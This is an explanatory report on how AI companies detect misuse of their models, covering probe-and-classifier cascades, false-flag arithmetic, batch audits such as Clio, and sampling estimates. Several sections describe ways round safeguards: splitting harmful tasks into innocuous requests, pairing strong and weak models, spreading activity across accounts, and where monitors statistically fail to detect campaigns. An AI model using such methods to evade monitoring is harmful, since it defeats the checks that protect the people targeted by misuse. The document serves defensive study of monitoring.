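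### What the final system achieved

In Anthropic's final version, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The decision on those exchanges uses a weighted average of both scores, with 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate language models do.

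| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four, and about 1/29 of that used by the last generation. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

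The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The full system would have refused about nine of every 1,000 exchanges that the probe escalated.

Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the probe did not cause it. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the last-generation system for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the two systems without a probe refused less than the final one does. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed for the checks.

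The security figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The reward scheme and half the questions also changed between campaigns. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the rate of vulnerabilities per thousand queries depends on who sends the queries.

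### A probe for cyber misuse

Anthropic's figures mostly concern weapons, which few customers ever bring up. Misuse is harder to detect in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. The AI company Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe, the recurrent classifier of Alfano and colleagues, for this problem. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor called Kimi K3. Both were set to flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set.

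The gap is partly due to training. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but it was trained on more than a million chunks labelled under the company's own cyber policy. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that received the policy in its prompt and judged each chunk once. The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers count. When catching any part of a harmful trace counts as success, the probe caught 94.1% of traces and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. At this setting, the probe's advantage is finding more of the places where the harm occurs, which helps a system that steers or interrupts the model at that moment. A company that only wants to know which sessions to investigate would gain much less from the probe.

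At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless traces, the share of harmful chunks caught fell to 65.0% for the probe and 27.7% for Kimi K3. The probe missed about five times as many harmful chunks as at the 5% setting.

Neither percentage predicts how often ordinary customers would see a false alarm. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless traces in the main test, where many harmless traces resemble attacks. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real programming work. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of those sessions, though it judged each session as a whole while the probe scored every token.

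How much the probe slows the service depends on whether it has its own graphics processor (GPU). Alfano and colleagues ran the monitored model on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe ran on a separate fifth GPU, the service produced 0.6% less text per second, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because there were five GPUs instead of four. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. At that size, sharing is cheaper unless the fifth GPU can serve more than one copy of the model.

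### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's researchers also worked on cyber misuse, and their findings informed the probes that the company now runs on Gemini. Their study covers only prompts. Their cascade has two thresholds, while Anthropic's has one. The probe clears low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. One such cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash read every prompt and had a slightly lower weighted error rate than Flash alone. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

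The error rates varied greatly with the kind of prompt, as these figures for the main probe and for Flash show.

| Kind of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |

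A single overall false-alarm rate would hide most of the variation between users. Security professionals would get false alarms about ten times as often as other programmers with the probe, and nearly 50 times as often with Flash. Anthropic's classifiers have a similar bias. The first version's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Anthropic's later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did.

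### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, which is similar to the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flags.

The check catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.05% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Of the 5,090 flags that day, 90 are correct, or 1.8%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

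share of flags that are correct = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Better recall would hardly change the result, since only 2% of the check's flags would be correct even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless exchange in 111,000. The base rate matters just as much, so the same check would be right more or less often on traffic with a different share of harmful exchanges.

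| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
| 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |

The last row resembles a benchmark in which half of the items are harmful. A check whose flags are right 99.9% of the time on such a benchmark can be right only 1.8% of the time in actual use, where harmful outputs are much rarer.

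Because misuse is rare, Google's team set its thresholds to try to minimise a total error in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. False alarms on harmless security questions counted less than either, because the team was willing to accept some.

### What happens after a flag

If the company in this example blocks every flagged response, it interrupts about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day, or 56 for every harmful one it stops. That is one exchange in 2,000, so most customers would seldom notice. Whether 56 interruptions are justified depends on what the harmful response would have made possible. Keeping one person from getting help with a biological weapon could justify far more interruptions than blocking a rude poem would.

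Anthropic accepted blocking far more harmless requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first because misuse could be catastrophic and it had not yet trained a more precise classifier. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology interventions by about 85% in its tests. The company calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", which it can widen or narrow for each model. Claude Opus 5 is much weaker than Anthropic's strongest models at turning software flaws into attacks, and Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

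A company can also make each false alarm less disruptive for customers. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 5, so the customer still gets an answer. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer flagged requests. Security professionals, who run into more false alarms than most people, can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with fewer blocks.

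If a flag only sends the exchange to a second model, nearly all of the first check's flags can be false without causing much trouble. At the 5.5% escalation rate of Anthropic's probe, the company in the example would escalate 550,000 exchanges a day, of which at most 100 would be harmful. More than 99.98% of the flags would be false, but each would only require some extra computation and perhaps cause a short delay. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the same arrangement on Opus 5, where the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads. A harmless request can therefore trigger a flag because of a document that came with it.

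The second model reduces the number of false flags a hundredfold, to about 5,000, but they still make up 98% of all flags. Adding a third model would help less than its test scores suggest, because both earlier checks flagged the harmless exchanges that remain, and a third model would probably flag many of them too.

A low share of correct flags causes the most trouble in human review. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 5,090 flags, finding the 90 harmful exchanges takes about 424 hours, or 53 eight-hour workdays. If the company skipped the review and closed an account after a single flag, about 98% of the closures would affect people who had done nothing wrong. One flag is therefore a reasonable basis for withholding a response but a poor basis for punishing a customer. Reviewers need some way to choose which flags to read first, such as starting with accounts that have several.

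### What a low flag rate leaves out

A low flag rate shows that a check seldom interrupts people, but not how much misuse it catches. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero. In the example, the check could produce the same 5,090 flags a day whether it caught 90 of 100 harmful exchanges or 90 of 1,000, which is a recall of 9%. Even if the company's reviewers read every flag without a mistake, they couldn't tell which had happened, because they would find 90 correct flags in both cases.

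Researchers instead measure recall on test sets, where they know which items are harmful, and recall can be lower on real traffic. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92.1% of the harmful traces generated by their automated attacker, but only 72.7% of those from actual deployment. Even the lower figure covers only misuse that the labelling system recognised. To find out what a check misses in use, a company has to search the exchanges that the check did not flag, as a batch audit does.

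## Which misuse can be seen only across many outputs, and which only in one?

A batch audit can also find misuse in which no output is harmful by itself. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's interface, or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how many clicks there are, where they go and how many accounts make them.

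### Misuse made up of harmless outputs

Coordinated accounts are also hard to recognise from a single output. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned in 2026. One cluster wrote social media comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many people sincerely hold that view, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, so a single comment is not evidence of misuse. The apparent covert campaign behind the comments broke the rules.

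A seller who asks for one advertisement is an ordinary customer, and becomes a spammer mostly by flooding a marketplace with them. Sumers and colleagues monitored how people used Claude after Anthropic let it operate computers in October 2024. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertisement spam.

Large-scale copying of a model also consists of ordinary exchanges. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, which is a standard method when the stronger model's owner permits it. A single exchange may contain only a programming question and a good answer, and the copying becomes apparent when someone collects millions of such exchanges.

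A company can often detect these kinds of misuse by counting, by comparing texts or by linking accounts. Split tasks are harder, because someone has to understand what the requests achieve in combination. Pramod and colleagues define a split task formally. A user with a harmful aim *h* sends *k* requests, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, such that

{*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ} ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together accomplish the aim, but no single request does. Harmful tasks in the benchmark have 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7.

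This definition does not require every request to look harmless. In the researchers' worked example, the agent drafts an email meant to steal passwords at message 14 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flow check could catch that email, but it is much less likely to catch misuse when every request is one that an honest user might also send. The definition also does not specify how many requests a monitor must see before the aim becomes clear. Two of the seven may be enough, or the monitor may need all of them.

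### How much harm the pieces can add up to

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measures what a user can achieve by giving a capable model the difficult, harmless part of a job and a weaker model the easy, harmful part. In one test, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced it alone, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, did so in about 3% of attempts at most. Together they succeeded in 43%, although Opus wrote only ordinary code. The gain depends on the weaker model. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of single attempts alone and 50% with Opus. Another language model, GPT-4, judged all the results, so the exact rates are less certain than the size of the increase.

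*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and between 45% and 51% when it received them as harmless-looking pieces, depending on how well the pieces were chosen. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those answers were lucky guesses. Splitting helped much less with models that seldom refused. For example, o3-mini answered 78% of the questions directly and about 82% in pieces.

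The pieces were also hard to detect. A standard classifier that judged each prompt alone reached an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When a larger language model judged a user's most suspicious prompts together, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

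### What companies have found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software divided attacks on about 30 organisations into small technical jobs for many copies of Claude, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the operators said they were doing defensive security tests. Together, the jobs made up attempted break-ins, a handful of which succeeded. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, more than a person could have typed.

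Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. A company can measure a request rate only across many requests, but it can do so without reading any of the text. A high rate is weak evidence of misuse by itself, because honest customers also run fast automated programs.

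Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid for more messages after using up a quota. A single output looked like a character's reply in an ordinary role-playing app. Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", although in a few sampled cases the model's reasoning identified the harm.

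The studio's instructions told the personas never to admit that they were automated. An honest role-playing app could give the same instruction, but here it looks damning because of how the studio advertised the apps. Even someone who read all 2.36 million messages might therefore need to see the advertisements too. Most of the accounts had come through networks that resell access to Claude. Anthropic often disrupts these networks through its general checks for account abuse.

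The same report attributes the largest copying campaign Anthropic has measured to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each, which is within the range of a busy commercial program. A single exchange might show Claude solving a software problem and writing out its reasoning, but the exchanges together showed a system for collecting that reasoning as training data. To find such campaigns, Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account data and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation before acting.

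Four more cases from the report show how varied the evidence can be.

| Operation | What one output showed | What the whole showed | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | A news article | About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, some giving one story opposite slants | Continuing investigations of influence operations |
| One person in Bangladesh | A few political headlines and stories in Bengali | A stream of invented news from 29 accounts, always in batches of the same size | Internal investigation |
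| One person in Kenya | A tweet praising a minister | Sets of exactly 50 tweets posing as public opinion | A tip from OpenAI about earlier activity |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Part of a control program | Three missile and rocket projects, including a rocket that the group test-fired | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work |

Some of these operations also left clues in single exchanges. The Kenyan user told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from the public. Nothing would have looked wrong in a single tweet, but a check of the whole exchange could have caught that instruction. Alibaba's system added the same text to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic now has classifiers that look for such attempts.

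Refusals can also lead users to split up their work. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests made by an Iranian user who was building surveillance software, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the same user spread the work over smaller sessions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-speaking ChatGPT users similarly asked for malware step by step after the model had blocked direct requests.

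These cases can't show how common aggregate misuse is, because companies can report only the operations they find, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones.

### When one output is enough

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to change how well it spreads and evades immunity. The content alone was enough to trigger the block. The work was also planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists.

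An average over that platform's traffic could easily have hidden the request among the other scientists' ordinary work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searching the aggregate activity helped here to find who else was involved after a single request had raised concern.

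### Faint signals and strong ones

A calculation shows why some misuse cannot be seen in single items and some cannot be seen in totals. Suppose a monitor scores every item and the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve. A test that flags 0.1% of harmless items has a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above their average score. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

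Now suppose a campaign consists of 2,500 items and misuse raises each score by 0.1 standard deviations. An item's score then has to be 2.99 standard deviations above its new average to reach the threshold, which happens about 0.14% of the time. The monitor flags harmful items barely more often than harmless ones.

Adding the scores together makes a large difference. If the items are independent, the shift in the sum grows with the number of items *n*, but the random spread grows only with its square root. Measured against that spread, the sum shifts by

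0.1 × √2,500 = 0.1 × 50 = 5 standard deviations.

A test on the sum with the same 0.1% false-positive rate catches about 97% of such campaigns.

The gain comes from keeping the scores. With only the flags from the single-item test, the company would expect 2.5 flags in a harmless set of 2,500 and 3.5 in the campaign. It would have to wait for nine flags to hold false alarms near 0.1%, and would then catch only about 1% of campaigns.

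The reverse case has one item that misuse shifts by 8 standard deviations, among 2,499 ordinary ones. The standardised sum moves by only

8 / √2,500 = 0.16 standard deviations,

so the test on the sum catches the set 0.17% of the time, hardly more than its false-positive rate. A single-item test does far better, even after a correction for making 2,500 checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm in the whole set at 0.1%, each check may have a false-positive rate of only 0.1% / 2,500, or 0.00004%. This raises the threshold to 4.94 standard deviations, and the harmful item still exceeds it 99.9% of the time.

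| Misuse in a set of 2,500 items | Caught by corrected single-item checks | Caught by a test on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Every item shifted by 0.1 | 0.17% | 97% |
| 50 items shifted by 2 | 8% | 14% |
| One item shifted by 8 | 99.9% | 0.17% |

Neither method catches everything the other does, and each misses almost everything that the other catches in the first and last rows. A company that ran both would still miss most campaigns like the one in the middle row. To look for those, it could add up only the most suspicious scores, much as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had a model read only each user's most suspicious prompts.

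Their results also suggest how large the shift might be in a split task. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations per request. A test on the summed scores would then need about 195 independent requests to catch 97% of tasks. With 12 requests, the most the researchers allowed per question, it would catch about 3%. The shift might be larger in ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts in this comparison were pieces of other biology questions and closely resembled the harmful ones.

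If a task were split perfectly, each request would score exactly the same as an honest user's, so adding up the scores of many requests would not reveal the misuse. A monitor could find such a task only by reading the requests together and working out what they achieve.

### When the scores are not independent

The 97% depends on the items being independent, and one customer's items seldom are. A chemistry student's questions may all score slightly high because they are about chemistry. If any two scores in a set have a correlation of ρ, the sum of *n* scores shifted by δ moves by

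δ√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) standard deviations.

With a correlation of 0.01, the shift for the 2,500-item campaign falls from 5 to 0.98, and the share of campaigns caught falls from 97% to under 2%. More data would hardly help, because the shift can never exceed δ / √ρ, which is 1 in this example. Even a correlation of 0.001 would reduce the share caught to about 34%.

A company that overlooked the correlation would also raise too many false alarms. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless sets when items are independent would flag about 27% of them at a correlation of 0.01. Comparing the student with other chemistry students removes some of the shared effect, but the company must then know which customers are alike.

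Correlation matters less for the single-item test, because the correction for 2,500 checks keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1% however the items are related. The test depends more on the assumption that harmless items' scores follow a bell curve, which puts almost none of them 5 or more standard deviations above the average. In real traffic, a novelist or a security teacher may produce harmless items that score this high, and the threshold would have to rise.

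### Which outputs belong together?

The calculation also assumes that someone has gathered the campaign's 2,500 items. If other customers' items are mixed in, they add random variation but no signal. If the campaign is split across accounts, each account has less signal. An account with 100 of the 2,500 items has a shift of 1 standard deviation, and a test on its sum would catch it 1.8% of the time.

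| Items added together | Share from the campaign | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 25,000 | 10% | 6.6% |
| 10 million | 0.025% | 0.13% |

The company could try many ways of grouping the items, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1% across a million groupings, it would have to raise the threshold from 3.09 to about 6 standard deviations. The test would then catch the campaign only 16% of the time, even if one of the groupings was exactly right.

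Grouping outputs by account does not always group them by person. One person ran the Bangladeshi operation with 29 accounts. While investigating research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had written a whole grant application in about an hour. A total for that account would combine all the customers' activity and show little about any one of them.

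Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assumed that a company can trace all of a user's requests to that user, but precision still fell when the user mixed in many harmless requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did not make this assumption and tested attacks spread over several accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks. Pooling evidence from related conversations helped, but less so as harmless traffic grew.

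Another company may also hold some of the outputs involved in the same misuse. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the capable model's owner would have seen only requests for ordinary code, because the harmful step took place on a different model. No audit of that owner's records could have found the misuse. Companies can partly fill this gap by sharing what they find, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the Kenyan operation.

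## How does a batch audit of outputs work, and what does it find?

A popular model handles millions of exchanges a day, far more than people can read, and nobody knows in advance which ones are related. Anthropic has published two methods that use language models for the first reading. Clio groups conversations from many accounts by topic. Hierarchical summarisation condenses one account's activity into a report for a human reviewer.

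### Sorting conversations by subject

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the sorting works. An analyst takes a random sample of conversations and picks a question to ask about each, such as what task the user wants done. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, answers the question for every conversation in a sentence or two. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.

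An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could reveal how large a campaign must be to form its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name describes what sets the cluster apart. A large run can produce thousands of clusters, and the model arranges them into broader groups for analysts to browse. In WildChat, for example, one user wanted a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster on social media captions, within a broader group on digital marketing.

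The analyst's question determines which conversations are grouped together. Grouping by subject matter would split a spammer's advertisements for shoes, loans and holidays across several clusters, but asking how the user writes prompts might bring them together.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first reading. At that rate, 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900. A person who spent five minutes on each conversation would need more than 8,000 hours for 100,000 of them.

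When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it adds several privacy protections. The models leave out names and other identifying details, and the system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

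Safety investigations skip the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A minimum size would hide a cluster that came from one persistent person, whom investigators may need to find. Investigators can also trace results back to individual accounts, so Anthropic lets only a small number of employees see the results.

### How accurate are the clusters?

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers think the model's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the lower accuracy, since it affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations. Some subjects, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific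 health advice, also overlapped.

Employees checked the individual steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

These tests show that Clio can sort large subjects correctly, but a misuse campaign may be a tiny part of a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 conversations, of which 10 come from someone planning a fraud. The naming model reads 50 summaries from the cluster, and there is only a 40% chance that they include any of the 10. Even if they do, the model probably won't mention the fraud in the cluster's name, because it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries.

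A cluster's average score can also hide the fraud. Clio can rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is. If the 10 conversations score 5 and the other 990 score 1, the average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### What Clio found

Clio works best when many accounts do the same thing. In one large cluster, different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. They also removed a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough that a search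 for matching text would have missed them. In each case, people reviewed the cluster before acting. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster.

Analysts can make a rare pattern easier to see by first narrowing the sample. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

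Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers. Claude gave each conversation in a sample of 500,000 a concern score, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they differed pointed to possible errors. The classifiers often flagged job applications, harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, they flagged 60% of conversations.

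The 60% only approximates recall, because some conversations in that cluster may have been within the rules. The comparison also depends on one model's scores being correct. Those scores agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the existing safety tools had already flagged half of them. Any kind of misuse that both the classifiers and Claude miss would not show up in the comparison.

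The published results cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic also ran Clio on some of the traffic from its API customers for safety investigations, but excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts. A company can audit only the data it has stored, so better clustering would not help it find misuse by zero-retention customers.

### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

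Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The basic method is the same, but Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers use it. In a 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR wrote their own questions and received the resulting clusters, each from a sample of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic passes any clusters that reveal misuse to its safeguards team.

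The pilot showed that the results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and a badly worded one can produce misleading clusters. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks, but outside researchers could practise only on WildChat, where they could compare the clusters with the conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat failed on real traffic to Claude, where casual and creative use is less common.

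Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster names can make behaviour look worse than it was. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and gives no option to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The naming instructions also slightly favour names that describe harm, which helps investigators notice real problems but exaggerates minor ones. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". The accuracy figures from 2024 don't apply to such judgements, because those tests covered only conversation topics.

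Each conversation goes into just one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a user asks for help with a CV and then with a phishing email, the conversation may appear only under job applications. The system also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a cluster can combine unrelated activities.

Outside tests of the privacy protections have had mixed results. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's clusters and could not. But in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they ran through a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system impractical. Unlike Clio, the alternative described in *Urania* (2025) guarantees differential privacy,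 which mathematically limits how much the published results can reveal about any one person's data.

### Reading one account's activity

Clio gives investigators a broad view of many users, but they may also need to know what one account has been doing. Sumers and colleagues developed hierarchical summarisation for this purpose and described it in February 2025. An exchange may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. A model first summarises each one in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user was trying to do and any effects outside the conversation.

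The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the account. Suppose an account has 500 exchanges of 20,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Summarizing each exchange in 300 tokens would reduce this to 150,000, few enough for a model to read at once.

The report describes the different things the account has been used for, assesses possible harms and cites representative exchanges. The model also assigns the account one of several levels of harm, which its instructions define with examples. Anthropic uses the level to decide which reports its reviewers read. If a report suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited exchanges and also a random sample of others, because the model may have chosen its citations to fit its conclusion. Reading 20 exchanges at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, whereas reading all 500 would take about 42 hours.

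Under its instructions, the model must also flag clearly harmful activity that isn't on the list of harms. In use, the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors (the chemicals used to make explosives) and components, which were not on the list. A classifier trained only to recognise listed harms could easily have missed these attempts.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges, which came from real use and from internal tests. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At those rates, about 20 of the 500 summaries in the example would be too inaccurate to rely on, and about 10 would leave out something important. These errors hardly matter when 400 exchanges show the same spam, but matter much more when a single exchange is the only evidence that a business is fraudulent.

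A summary can also omit a detail that matters only when it recurs. In the Kenyan influence operation, a summary might have recorded that the user asked for tweets praising a minister, but not that the user asked for exactly 50. The model that wrote the account's report could not then have detected that the number was always the same.

Sumers and colleagues published no accuracy figures for the reports on whole accounts, which are harder to check because they contain more inference. They compared the assigned levels of harm with reviewers' judgements, but the reviewers read the same reports first. If a report left out the harm, the reviewer had little reason to open the exchanges, so this comparison could easily overestimate recall.

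Anthropic has since used the method to look for harmful cyber activity. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes several cases that investigators worked on with both Clio and hierarchical summarisation. In one, a commercial influence service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, and Claude decided whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts. In another, fraudsters posing as recruiters had Claude rewrite their messages in fluent English. Anthropic also used classifiers in these investigations, so the cases don't show what either batch method would have found alone.

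### Estimating how much misuse there is

A company may also want to know how common misuse is. Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to estimate this, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A random sample gives a better estimate. Once a batch is complete, the company can select outputs from it, each with an equal chance, and have reviewers read them carefully.

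Suppose reviewers read 3,000 outputs and find no misuse. If the true share of harmful outputs is *p*, the probability of a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

At *p* = 0.1%, the chance that the sample contains no harmful outputs is just under 5%. If the true share were 0.1% or more, the sample would have contained a harmful output at least 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. For a clean sample of *n* outputs, the bound is roughly 3 / *n*.

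At 10 million outputs a day, an upper bound of 0.1% still allows up to 10,000 harmful ones. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, as in the earlier example, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 3% chance of containing any of them. Lowering the bound to 100 a day would take a clean sample of about 300,000, or 25,000 hours of reading at five minutes each. These figures assume that reviewers catch every harmful output in the sample. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

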